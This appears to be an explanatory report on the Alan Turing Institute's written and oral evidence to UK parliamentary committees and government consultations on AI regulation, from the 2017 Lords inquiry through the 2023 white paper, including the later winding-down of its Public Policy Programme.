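# The Alan Turing Institute's evidence to Parliament and consultation responses on UK AI regulation

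## The Institute and how it gives evidence

The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI), based at the British Library in London. Since 2016 its staff have given written and oral evidence to parliamentary committees and answered government consultations on how the country should govern AI. Most of its work on regulation came from its Public Policy Programme, which advised government departments and regulators. The Institute has no regulatory powers, and politicians and officials are free to ignore its advice.

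### Legal status and money

Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) founded the Institute in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder. Its original remit was data science. It added AI in 2017 on a government recommendation, according to The Conversation's profile, *Alan Turing Institute*, and eight more universities joined in 2018.

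The Institute is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, and its trustees set its direction. The Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* gives its charitable object as furthering education in the data sciences, particularly through research, knowledge exchange and public engagement. The object does not mention advising government, but the Institute's strategy lists expert advice among its main activities.

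The Institute is less independent financially than it is legally. In the year to March 2024 it had an income of £45 million, including £20.4 million from research councils and £10.3 million through a subsidiary that holds its defence and security partnership. In April 2024 EPSRC awarded it £100 million of core funding over five years, its first multi-year settlement since 2015. The trustees can refuse a minister's request, but the government provides much of the Institute's funding.

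The Public Policy Programme dates from 2018. The Oxford Internet Institute's *OII's Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme* (2018) announced Margetts, a political scientist and former director of the Oxford institute, as its first head and described its purpose as using data science and AI to improve public policy and services. Regulation became a large part of the programme's work. Its researchers wrote guidance with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, on how organisations should explain decisions made with AI. They also worked with Ofcom, the communications regulator, to measure the abuse that Premier League footballers received on Twitter. In 2024 the Council of Europe, the international human rights organisation, adopted a method Institute researchers had developed for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights.

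Staff of the programme also led the Institute's part in the AI Standards Hub, a partnership with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. The Hub set up a forum on AI standards for more than 30 regulatory bodies. So when people from the programme told Parliament how ready regulators were for AI, they knew those regulators at first hand but were also judging their own partners.

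### Inquiries and consultations

A select committee is a group of MPs, peers, or both that investigates a subject and reports with recommendations. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Call for evidence* (2017) shows how an inquiry begins. The Lords appointed the committee on 29 June 2017 and told it to report by the end of March 2018. Three weeks after its appointment, the committee published eleven questions; the tenth was whether government should regulate AI and, if so, how. Anyone could answer by 6 September, in at most six sides of A4, stating whether they wrote as an individual or for an organisation.

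A submission becomes evidence only if the committee accepts it, and the committee may then publish it. The committee also invites some people and organisations to answer questions in person, usually in public and on camera. Members can use written evidence in these hearings. In one session on AI, according to a transcript from UK Parliament, Baroness Chakrabarti read a government witness a line from a department's written submission and questioned him on it. Ministers often appear last. The Commons Business and Trade Committee closed its 2026 inquiry into AI and the workforce with a panel of three ministers. The transcript of that session, *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), starts at question 195.

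The committee then agrees a report, and the government replies in writing, by convention within two months. The government has to answer the recommendations but need not accept them, and it can take a long time to act on those it does accept. In May 2026 the top official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology updated the Public Accounts Committee on six recommendations about AI in government. According to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), the department had pushed most deadlines back from early 2026 to that autumn or later.

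In a consultation, a government department publishes a proposal with questions attached, as it did with the March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. Officials in the same department read the answers, and ministers publish a response that summarises them and announces what the government will do. There are no hearings, and no cross-party group reviews the answers. Departments do not always publish individual answers, so an outsider may learn what an organisation said only if the organisation publishes its answer itself.

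Parliamentary committees and government departments both issue "calls for evidence", so the term alone doesn't show which of them a submission was written for. The research network Responsible AI UK, for example, responded to the science department's call for evidence on its proposed AI Growth Lab, and no parliamentary committee was involved. Its *RAi UK Consultation Response to DSIT’s Call for Evidence* (2026) synthesises views it sought from the leaders of all the projects it funds.

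If the Institute persuades a committee, the committee publishes a recommendation, often with a footnote to the submission, and ministers must answer it. If it persuades an official, the policy may change without anyone outside the department knowing why. The published record therefore probably omits some of the Institute's influence, and there is no good way to tell how much.

### Who is speaking

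When people say that "the Turing" told Parliament something, they may mean a submission in the Institute's name, an appearance by a member of its staff, or the opinion of a professor with a Turing affiliation.

A submission in the Institute's name is the best evidence of an institutional position. After a workshop with the Metropolitan Police in October 2023, the Institute sent written evidence on live facial recognition to the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee. Even such submissions need to be read with some caution. The expert panel behind EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), the five-yearly review of the Institute's funding, was concerned that the Institute had no single function for approving its work and assuring its quality. Any team's advice would still carry the Turing name, so the panel recommended an assurance process. A paper from before that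 recommendation may reflect only the views of one group of researchers, without anyone else at the Institute having assessed it.

Some submissions identify the part of the Institute that wrote them. The title of The Alan Turing Institute's *The tools, practices and systems programme's response to Reproducibility and Research Integrity* names the single programme that answered the inquiry. Letters are another borderline case. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Letter from Alan Turing Institute on a ‘Commission on Artificial Intelligence’* (2016) is a statement by the Institute and belongs to a Commons inquiry into robotics and AI, but Parliament filed it as correspondence rather than evidence.

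Staff who appear for the Institute speak with varying authority. Sir Adrian Smith gave evidence as chief executive for the Science and Technology Committee's *Delivering a UK science and technology strategy* (2022), as did his successor, Jean Innes, for the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). More often, the witnesses have been specialists. UK Parliament's *The Alan Turing Institute* lists nine posts held by people who have represented it, five of them in public policy, from the director down to an ethics fellow. A chief executive can commit the organisation to a view, whereas an ethics fellow reports what the research supports and answers whatever members ask, without a colleague checking the wording first. A transcript therefore shows what the Institute's representative was willing to say in public, but not whether the trustees had a policy on the point.

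An academic's personal views are not evidence of the Institute's position, even if the academic has close ties to it. The Institute gives fellowships to researchers across its networks, including 51 in 2023–24, and a fellow who appears under a university's name speaks for neither body unless they say so. The witness list is usually the only guide to whom a witness represents. At the 2023 hearing, Neil Lawrence sat on the same panel as Innes, but the committee listed him as a Cambridge professor. *AI Policy's Missing Half* (Lawrence, 2026) reflects on a later committee appearance and is also written under his own name.

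Sometimes the list does not make clear which organisation a speaker represents. Big Innovation Centre's *Parliamentary Brief National Data Strategy* (2021) credits Adrian Weller both as an independent board member of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, and as the Institute's programme director for AI, so his remarks cannot safely be attributed to either. The brief calls the meeting an "Evidence Meeting", but it was organised by an all-party parliamentary group, not a select committee. Such groups are informal gatherings of interested MPs and peers, and the government does not have to reply to them.

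### What happened to the policy work

The five-yearly review was broadly favourable. EPSRC's panel carried it out during 2023, and the report came out in April 2024. That month, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) opened with the report's criticisms. The panel recommended that core funding continue, at no less than £15 million a year, on four conditions: new governance, a clearer strategy, a plan to implement it and a five-year financial plan. Under the founding agreement, every trustee had held a veto. The Institute rewrote its constitution in February 2024, and the chair now has a casting vote if the board is deadlocked.

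The panel's witnesses were divided on the Institute's policy advice. Some departments trusted the Institute, and the panel considered its guidance on AI for policymakers a significant achievement. Other officials complained that it could not respond as quickly as they needed. The underlying problem was that nobody had decided whether advising government was the Institute's job, which better management could not fix. The panel said EPSRC lacked the mandate and the money to give the Institute that role at scale, and asked funders and ministers to say clearly whether they wanted this.

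In 2025 ministers set out priorities for the Institute that did not include advising on AI regulation. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords that by May the Institute was closing at least 21 projects, and asked whether it would keep a leading role in advising on AI ethics and regulation. The science minister, Lord Vallance, replied by listing four priorities: health, the environment, defence and security, and fundamental AI. He later mentioned that the AI Standards Hub was continuing, according to the record of the exchange on the website Parallel Parliament (*Science and Innovation*, 2025).

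In July Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, wrote to the board proposing a shift to national security, defence and "sovereign" capability, meaning AI that the UK itself controls. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI* reported that a "significant" number of projects would close, finish or move elsewhere. Innes announced her resignation on 4 September. By then staff had made a whistleblowing complaint and the Charity Commission had opened a compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025).

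Both co-directors of the Public Policy Programme had also left. On 3 September a peer asked the government for its view of the programme's potential closure. Vallance's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), neither confirmed nor denied the closure. He said the Institute was independent, was consulting on concentrating its work on fewer projects, and was handling the matter internally. This fits poorly with his reply to the Lords a day earlier, also on Parallel Parliament, that the government was working closely with the Institute to deliver the science secretary's vision for it.

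The only account of the reasoning inside the Institute is second-hand. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reported that leaders had allegedly told a staff meeting that digital society and policy did not interest ministers. The science department told the magazine that an institute so reliant on public funding should expect the government to have some input. If the allegation is right, the programme lost its place because the government, its main customer, no longer wanted the work, and the quality of the programme's evidence had little to do with it. The research programme that followed in October fits that reading. *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (Horton, 2025) lists its three areas as defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health.

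The next review went further in the same direction. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), EPSRC's umbrella body, published the findings of a midterm review on 2 April 2026, the date of UKTN's article *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026). UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* credits the Institute with scientific excellence but calls its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The panel wanted a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, and UKRI asked for a plan by September. None of the main recommendations concerns advice on regulation.

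The Institute's chair, Doug Gurr, left for the Competition and Markets Authority (Research Live, *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*). The new chief executive, George Williamson, previously ran the government unit that builds devices for the intelligence agencies. He told an interviewer in October that national resilience would be the Institute's main focus (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). The funding pressure had eased a little by the end of November, with reviewers seeing "positive progress" on value for money (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’*).

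The Public Policy Programme may still exist formally, but it no longer appears to be a working team that could answer a consultation on AI regulation. The Alan Turing Institute seems never to have announced the programme's closure, and still had the programme's pages online in May 2026. But the newest item on the programme's impact page was from February 2025, and the site's main research menu did not list the programme. An October 2026 job advertisement in The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* does not include public policy among the Institute's mission areas. Florian Ostmann, who directed the programme's work on AI governance, moved to the London School of Economics (LSE) in March 2026 with Chris Thomas, who had regularly advised UK regulators, as LSE (2026) announced. Margetts is a senior adviser at LSE.

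No single team has clearly taken over the work of giving evidence. The Institute has not renounced it, as its website still has a section for submissions to government and parliamentary calls for evidence. Its most visible policy research now comes from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which published *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026), a study of the market for services that check AI systems. The centre, which specialises in security, is the most likely source of any future Institute evidence on AI. On wider questions of regulation, departments and committees can still turn to networks such as Responsible AI UK, the former Turing staff at the LSE, and academics speaking in a personal capacity.

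## Evidence to House of Lords committees in 2017 and 2021

### The proposed Commission on Artificial Intelligence

In October 2016 the Institute offered to take on a formal role in AI policy, just after the Commons Science and Technology Committee published a report on robotics and AI. The committee thought it too soon for rules covering the whole field, but wanted scrutiny of the ethics to start at once. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Institute, to set out principles for developing and using AI and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit it. The Commission's members would include computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and philosophers, as well as people from industry, charities and the public.

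Sir Alan Wilson, then the Institute's chief executive, wrote to the committee's chair, Stephen Metcalfe, on 21 October. He said that if the recommendation went ahead, the Institute "would very much welcome the opportunity to lead the creation of the Commission". Tech Monitor quoted the letter, called it a big step towards a national AI ethics board and reported that the Institute had agreed to work with the government. This overstated Wilson's offer, which was conditional and made to a group of MPs who could neither set up nor fund a commission. In the quoted passage, he took no position on what the regulation should be.

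The government published its reply to the MPs on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The next day the Royal Society (2017), the national academy of sciences, welcomed a signal that ministers would draw on outside expertise to find "the best principles and the soundest regulation". But in the 2017 budget ministers created a new advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) traced the decision partly to a recommendation from the Royal Society and the British Academy. The centre's work overlapped heavily with what the MPs had wanted the Institute to host.

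### David Barber on becoming the national AI institute

By then the Lords AI committee was taking evidence. It accepted a written submission from the Institute, and UK Parliament's *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence* lists this with submissions from Microsoft, IBM, the Royal Society and the governments of Canada and Japan. The committee also questioned two people from the Institute, and the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* contains both transcripts. The Public Policy Programme did not exist yet, and neither witness specialised in regulation.

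David Barber, a machine-learning researcher, gave evidence on 24 October 2017. A review of the AI industry involving the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall had just proposed a national role for the Institute, and the committee's chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, asked for the Institute's reaction. Barber thought the Institute would be delighted to become the national AI institute, but his "personal view" was that this would require significant restructuring and "a huge increase in funding".

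The restructuring was about staff. Most of the Institute's researchers were academics on secondment from their universities. Barber said that companies put teams of 40 or 50 people onto one specialised problem, and that the Institute could not do the same without many full-time researchers of its own. He agreed with Clement-Jones that the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, was one possible model.

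Barber said that EPSRC, the main public funder of AI research, gave the subject 1.48 per cent of its budget, or roughly £13 million a year. He compared this with the 230 million Canadian dollars that Canada had announced for AI in Montreal's universities alone, and with one German region's plans for 100 PhD places, nine research groups and ten professorships. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the British figure was yearly while the foreign programmes were announced as lump sums. Lord Hollick asked whether the Institute saw itself as an advocate for more funding. Barber replied "Absolutely", but did not know of anything it had published to make the case.

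The peers were more interested in data, particularly whether the NHS might give away valuable patient records to foreign companies. Barber thought the records were a great asset that the country should not undervalue, but he was just as worried that heavy regulation would leave them unused. He mentioned a "golden share", an arrangement under which companies pay something back to those who contributed the data. Clement-Jones asked whether the Institute could house a data trust, a body that looks after data on behalf of others. Barber answered that in a sense it could, but that no single country had enough radiology data, and any such system would have to cope with patients who later withdrew their consent. In a later letter published by UK Parliament, the science minister Amanda Solloway said that officials had worked on data trusts with the Institute and the Open Data Institute.

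Barber was also uneasy about large technology companies seeking privileged access to leading university departments. He said the deals were good for the university and almost certainly for the company, but someone needed to ask whether they were good for the country. He didn't propose a rule for them. When Lord Swinfen asked whether the law on the ownership of data was up to date, Barber asked him to be more specific, and the chairman decided to save the question for the lawyers.

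When asked for one recommendation, Barber said he wanted someone in government who understood machine learning and would fight for it. He thought there was "too much defeatism and fear" about AI and that the country could deal with the ethical issues as they arose. Clement-Jones wondered whether he was writing the Institute's job description, and Barber more or less agreed. His evidence is useful on what the Institute lacked in 2017, but his organisation stood to gain from what he said the country needed.

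### Mark Briers on misuse

Mark Briers, who directed the Institute's defence and security programme, appeared on 28 November with Chris Hankin, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, to discuss criminal and hostile uses of AI. Lord Swinfen asked whether some research was too dangerous to publish, and whether the government needed a way to restrict it, like the notices that ask the media not to reveal defence secrets.

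Briers agreed that AI researchers had an ethical duty to make sure their results did not lend themselves to obvious misuse. But he wanted "principles and guidelines" rather than definitive rules, with each algorithm judged separately. He gave the example of the 3D printer, whose designers may never have imagined that someone would print a weapon. Keeping printers off the market for that reason would also have meant losing their medical uses.

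The weakness of this position is that it leaves the judgment to researchers, who generally want to publish. Hankin described a partial remedy used at his own research institute, which passed papers to contacts at the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, before publication. Briers thought security vetting was right for some work but impractical for the whole field. When Hankin suggested the Institute might promote a common code of ethics, Briers said this could be part of the agenda.

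Briers expected the law to trail behind AI for a similar reason. He welcomed the new data protection rules, especially the duty to report breaches, which he hoped would push organisations to update their software. But he did not believe the rules covered every misuse of AI, because nobody could say what AI research would produce in five years' time. He thought close contact between lawmakers and researchers might help the law roughly keep pace. Hankin was less hopeful. He said prosecutors usually rely on existing offences and had brought most identity theft cases under fraud or computer misuse law.

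Clement-Jones, the chairman, then asked whether the Computer Misuse Act, the main law against hacking, needed updating. Both witnesses said the subject was outside their comfort zone, but he encouraged them to speculate. Briers said that, from his limited understanding, he suspected it did. When Clement-Jones pointed out that the Act dated from 1990, Briers concluded that it would need updating in the near future. This is weak evidence that the Institute wanted the Act reformed, because Briers was responding to the chairman's prompts on a subject outside his expertise.

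Briers was better placed to answer when Lord Hollick asked for the most important recommendation the committee could make. He said companies would soon be spending far more on AI, so public spending on security research should rise in proportion. Here too, the witness ran a programme that would have been a natural recipient of the money.

### A forecast about AI malware

In several years as a cybersecurity specialist in industry, Briers had seen no AI malware on corporate networks. He did not count WannaCry, which had disrupted organisations around the world that May, as AI malware. He expected this to change over the next five to ten years (late 2022 to late 2027). He thought states would have AI weapons first and a wider group of attackers would have them within about ten years, because many of the attack methods in common use in 2017 had arguably started with states a decade earlier.

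Viscount Ridley was sceptical. He remembered "blood-curdling" presentations 10 or 15 years earlier that had warned that viruses would soon make computing impossible. Briers replied that the warnings had helped, because governments and companies had improved their defences.

Briers was right about the direction. General AI models can now find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them, well within his ten-year forecast. Whether AI malware has arrived depends on what counts as AI malware. Briers made a similar point when the chairman asked him about WannaCry, saying that it depended on how one defined AI. If a criminal asks a language model to write an ordinary virus, the virus does the same harm as any other, but on a strict reading it falls outside the forecast because it contains no AI.

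The order he predicted, with states first and everyone else later, seems to be the weaker part of his prediction. It assumes that states build the weapons and others eventually copy them. Companies now sell powerful general models to the public, so a state and a criminal gang can start using the same model in the same week. This is closer to the evidence of Hankin, who told the committee that the methods of states and organised criminals were already becoming hard to tell apart, and that ready-made software libraries let people use machine learning without understanding it deeply. If Hankin was right, it would often be difficult to establish who had used an AI weapon first.

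### The committee's report and the government's reply

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* on 16 April 2018. The committee concluded that AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage" and that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI in their own sectors, provided they had enough money and powers. It proposed five ethical principles as a shared framework, which could support later regulation if necessary.

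Neither Barber nor Briers had argued for this, and it is closer to what other witnesses said. Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the committee that the biggest risk was regulating too early, and that he could think of only one attempt to regulate a technology in advance that had really worked. Marko Balabanovic of Digital Catapult, an organisation that helps companies adopt new technology, appeared alongside Barber and spoke more directly about regulation. He doubted that the process could be entirely voluntary, but he expected the rules to vary by sector and existing structures, such as those in healthcare, to adapt.

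The committee's recommendations on misuse are closer to the Institute's evidence. The committee wanted research funders to insist that applicants show they are aware of how others might misuse their work. This would make the duty that Briers described partly enforceable, since a researcher who ignored it could lose a grant, but it would not ban publication. The committee also wanted the government's cybersecurity strategy to consider AI, and asked for research on protecting datasets from sabotage. Its summary does not call for the general rise in security research funding that Briers had put first, or mention the Computer Misuse Act. Hankin had agreed with Briers on most points, so the Institute may not deserve sole credit for the recommendations that match its evidence.

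The committee went further on opaque technology than either Institute witness. It warned that regulators might have to prohibit such technology in significant and sensitive areas of life if companies did not make their AI systems more intelligible.

The government replied at the end of June, as UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records. In their covering letter, the ministers Gyimah and James (2018) called the report "well-informed". The reply gave much of the work to new organisations. According to WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report*, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would advise ministers and regulators, and would work with the new Office for AI to help design data trusts. Those bodies would also consult the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, about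 who is liable when AI causes harm. Ministers were less supportive on intelligibility, agreeing that transparency mattered but arguing that too much emphasis on it could deter development.

The Institute had a smaller role, supporting a new industrial master's programme in AI, according to Computer Weekly. The programme addressed Barber's complaint about the shortage of graduates. The Competition and Markets Authority was to get a new team of data scientists and economists in response to the committee's worries about data monopolies.

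In a May 2022 Lords debate on a follow-up report, a peer who had worked on both inquiries wanted to settle what regulation suited "genuinely high risk" uses, and hoped the Institute would take this forward through the AI Standards Hub (Parallel Parliament, 2022). Lord Holmes, another member of the original committee, went further in June 2026, calling for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused" AI bill "now" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

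### David Leslie on policing and justice

Policing was one of the high-risk uses, and in 2021 the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into it. David Leslie, the Institute's ethics theme lead, gave evidence on 20 July with Michael Wooldridge, the head of computer science at Oxford. Leslie said much more about rules than Barber or Briers had, according to the transcript in the committee's *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021).

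Leslie said that a person can hold between three and eight variables in mind at once, while an advanced machine learning system can relate millions. This helps scientists find patterns in astronomical or biochemical data. But if the data describe people and how they live, some of the patterns will be the results of past discrimination, and a system too complex to understand can reproduce them without anyone noticing. He therefore argued that systems applied to social data must be interpretable, meaning that people can follow how the systems reach their results.

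Baroness Primarolo asked how anyone could know that such a system worked properly. Leslie proposed assurance cases, which are structured arguments backed by documents. A design team first states a goal, for instance that the system should be robust. It works out what properties the system needs to meet that goal, then records each step taken to build them in. An outsider can then check the argument for gaps. Leslie accepted that assurance cases did not solve what Wooldridge had called brittleness, the tendency of these systems to fail suddenly and unpredictably.

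When Lord Hunt asked about facial recognition, Leslie raised two objections. The first was that developers had trained the systems largely on pictures of white men, and the systems performed unevenly across skin tones and social groups. Better data might fix that. He also objected that live cameras that identify passers-by take away the anonymity people rely on when they protest or meet, and collect personal data without informed consent. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate system.

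Wooldridge described a system that police in Durham had trained on old custody records to advise officers on whether to release a suspect. He thought the work was careful, but feared that a tired officer would later simply do what the system recommended. Leslie was also concerned about over-reliance, and wanted both technical and ethical training for the people who build and use such systems. He thought the public could learn too. The Institute and the Information Commissioner's Office had run two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, while preparing their guidance on explaining AI decisions. He said every participant had stressed how much difference it made to learn some basic statistics.

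The chair, Baroness Hamwee, wanted principles that the committee could recommend. Leslie asked for action at three levels:

- Principles for every sector, going beyond existing data protection, equality and human rights law. They would hold designers and users responsible for a system's long-term social effects, its safety, its fairness and its data, and make them document and justify what they did.
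- More specific principles for law enforcement, building on ALGO-CARE, a framework by the legal scholar Marion Oswald that covers matters such as whether a police algorithm is lawful and whether it only advises.
- Red lines. Leslie named some biometric surveillance, some predictive policing and software that claims to detect emotions as candidates, and argued that systems with potentially devastating effects "should simply not be released into the world".

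Leslie also backed a public register of algorithms. The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, had suggested one for criminal justice, and he thought the committee should consider extending it to the whole public sector. People could use the register to find out when, where and how the authorities were using systems that affected them. It would not have to contain the code.

Leslie wanted to "codify and institutionalise" principles and to prohibit some uses, which went much further than Briers's guidelines. But the two specialists were answering different questions. Briers was discussing researchers who publish algorithms that others might misuse, while Leslie was discussing police use of algorithms on the public, where the state has power over the person affected and someone wrongly identified may be arrested. Guidelines for researchers are compatible with firm limits on the police,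 so the difference does not by itself show that the Institute had changed its mind.

Leslie did not say which body would keep the register, check the assurance cases or decide where the red lines lay. Hamwee noticed this gap and ended the session by asking both witnesses to consider afterwards who the regulator should be and what its terms of reference should be.

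## The 2023 white paper and the Commons inquiry into AI governance

### The white paper's design

Hamwee had asked who should regulate police technology. In March 2023 the government gave a general answer for AI in every sector: the regulators that already existed. Ministers set out the plan in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), known as the white paper. Each regulator would apply five principles within its own remit:

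- safety, which includes security and reliability
- transparency, including explanations of how a system works where they are appropriate
- fairness
- accountability for how organisations govern their AI
- redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

The government wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology. Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, gave the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice. A central function inside government, which would not be a regulator, would monitor risks across the economy, look for gaps between regulators and check whether the arrangement was working.

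Ministers decided not to give the principles legal force at first, because they feared that rigid new requirements would hold back innovation. They expected to introduce a statutory duty later, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Having due regard means taking the principles seriously but not necessarily putting them first. However, ministers would not legislate if regulators applied the principles well without a duty.

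### The 2022 study of regulators

The Institute had already studied whether regulators could do this job. The Office for AI commissioned the research, and the Institute's Public Policy Programme published it in 2022 as *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*. The researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors, and a working group of regulators commented throughout. Interviews can identify what regulators think they lack, but they are a poor measure of how well a regulator would handle a real case. Public bodies are also unlikely to tell government-funded researchers that they have enough money.

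The researchers found that many regulators were at an early stage with AI, lacked skills and money, and did not coordinate enough with each other. Because regulators shared these problems, the researchers proposed an "AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub" that regulators could join voluntarily. The hub would map risks, look for gaps in regulation, train staff and build AI tools for regulators to use in their own work.

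The researchers recommended that a politically independent centre of excellence in AI, with links to the research community, host the hub. The Institute closely fits that description, so it could have gained from its own recommendation, as it could have from Barber's evidence in 2017. However, the regulators interviewed had also stressed independence.

The Institute later noted that the white paper cited the study. Several of the hub's proposed tasks, including assessing risks and looking for gaps, are also among the central function's tasks. But the government put the function in a department and said many responses to an earlier policy paper had argued for stronger coordination. So the study was probably one influence among several.

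### Marion Oswald's evidence to the Commons

While the government was consulting on the white paper, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was holding an inquiry into AI governance. The evidence list in the committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) has 103 entries, none in the Institute's name. David Leslie submitted evidence under his own name, listed with his posts at the Institute and at Queen Mary University of London. Marion Oswald, whose ALGO-CARE framework Leslie had recommended to the Lords, also submitted evidence.

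Oswald also appeared in person on 24 May 2023, as a researcher at both the Institute and Northumbria University. She chaired the committee that advises West Midlands Police on the ethics of its data projects. According to the parliamentary transcript, she told MPs that police made quite limited use of advanced AI, and that a surprising number of forces still worked with Excel spreadsheets. Nobody had a complete picture, because there was no central public record. Each force decided for itself whether to build or buy a tool, and there was no agreed standard for judging whether it worked.

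Earlier that morning, MPs had questioned the scientist who tested the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system for the National Physical Laboratory. His report had found no significant demographic bias. Oswald pointed out that this finding depended on how readily the system was set to report a match. At one looser setting, it had wrongly identified 33 people, 22 of whom were black. An officer who does not understand the settings therefore cannot tell how far to trust a match.

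She called the white paper a "good first step" and agreed that rules should depend on context. But she thought the principles were too general for police work. She described a tool that searches intelligence records for new members of a criminal gang. A note that someone was standing in a certain street may mean nothing, but it tends to count against them once it goes into the software. An expert has to work out what fairness or transparency requires of such a tool before anyone builds it.

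Oswald also disputed the decision to regulate only uses of AI. She said that software that is said to detect emotions has such a doubtful scientific basis that criminal justice might have to do without it altogether. Her one recommendation was a statutory framework for policing, with an independent advisory body that would review each AI project from start to finish. This went well beyond a duty of due regard. She stated that her view on whether police forces should have to publish records of their algorithms was a personal one.

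### What the Institute asked for

The Alan Turing Institute supported the white paper's basic approach in its consultation response. It restated its main recommendations that September in evidence to a Lords inquiry into large language models, the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It still thought that a sectoral approach based on principles was "crucial", but it worried that these models do not fit into sectors. Companies can build products for banks, schools and hospitals on the same model, so a fault in it may concern several regulators or none. The Institute also thought it impractical to regulate only high-risk uses, because nobody could predict the risk of every possible use.

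The Institute wanted the government to prioritise putting the principles on a statutory footing. Regulators have different mandates and powers, so they would interpret the same principle differently. Companies might then face contradictory rules or seek out the least demanding regulator. The Institute was right about the problem, but a duty to have due regard to the principles would do little to solve it, because each regulator would still decide what they meant. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, later told peers that some regulators privately doubted the duty would affect their decisions. He suggested making regulators report to Parliament and measuring their progress.

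A stronger central function might resolve the conflicting interpretations. The Institute asked the government to explain what powers the function would have, and wanted it to be able to settle conflicts between regulators. It also wanted the function to be independent enough to assess the policy without a conflict of interest, since officials would otherwise be judging their own department's plan. The Institute did not explain how the function could overrule regulators that have their own legal powers and duties. Giving it that power would probably also require legislation, and more than the due regard duty would.

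The Institute complained that the white paper gave regulators new work but no new funding. Large regulators such as Ofcom had been building up expertise, but smaller ones might not be able to. The Institute suggested a shared team of experts to help them, similar to the hub it had proposed in 2022.

It also wanted regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products, to involve several regulators at once. Otherwise, a company could test a product with one regulator and later find that another objected. Sir Patrick Vallance, who later became science minister, had already recommended such a sandbox in a review for the government.

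The Institute was vaguer about liability. One company may develop a foundation model (a general model that others can adapt), a second may adapt it, and a third may sell the finished product. If the product harms someone, each company can blame the others. The Institute asked the government to clarify who was liable and to coordinate with other countries, but did not say which company should pay.

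The Institute thought the white paper neglected deliberate misuse. Clearer liability would not help much against it, because people planning an extreme attack may already expect to go to prison. The government would have to intervene before an attack, which is difficult if it regulates only how people use AI and not the developers.

### David Leslie on large technology companies

Leslie had made a more radical criticism to the all-party parliamentary group on AI on 13 June, eight days before the consultation closed. Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) contains his statement. He argued that the white paper treated five very different principles as if they were alike. Regulators could enforce fairness through the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act, and many existing laws protected people's safety, but transparency, accountability and redress had no comparable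 legal basis.

This is a better argument for legislation than the one about inconsistent interpretations, because it shows where the law is missing. It also suggests that a duty on regulators would not be enough, because a regulator can have regard for transparency and still lack the power to make a company disclose anything.

Leslie's other objection was that the white paper treated the private sector as "a kind of monolith". A few large companies controlled the data, computing power and software that smaller firms depended on, and he wanted the law to treat the two groups differently. He proposed making the producers of large base models legally responsible for their systems' output and its effects. He cited as a precedent the English common law on public utilities, which obliged some dominant businesses to serve all customers and charge reasonable prices.

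He also cited a new national survey by the Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62 per cent of respondents chose laws and regulations that ban some uses and guide the rest. The result shows support for regulation in general, but not whether people would prefer a new regulator, a duty on existing ones or Leslie's utility model.

Sulabh Soral of the consultancy Deloitte told the same meeting that hard regulation could help the biggest companies, because they are the ones that capture regulators. Leslie's plan to reserve the heaviest duties for those companies partly answers this objection, though they would still have the most money to spend on lawyers and lobbying. Soral liked the white paper, but he said his colleagues doubted that regulators could coordinate without a statutory obligation to do so.

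The Institute did not adopt the utility model in its own September answers on the white paper. It also differed from Leslie on liability, asking for clarity where he had named the companies he wanted to hold responsible.

### Florian Ostmann's case for existing regulators

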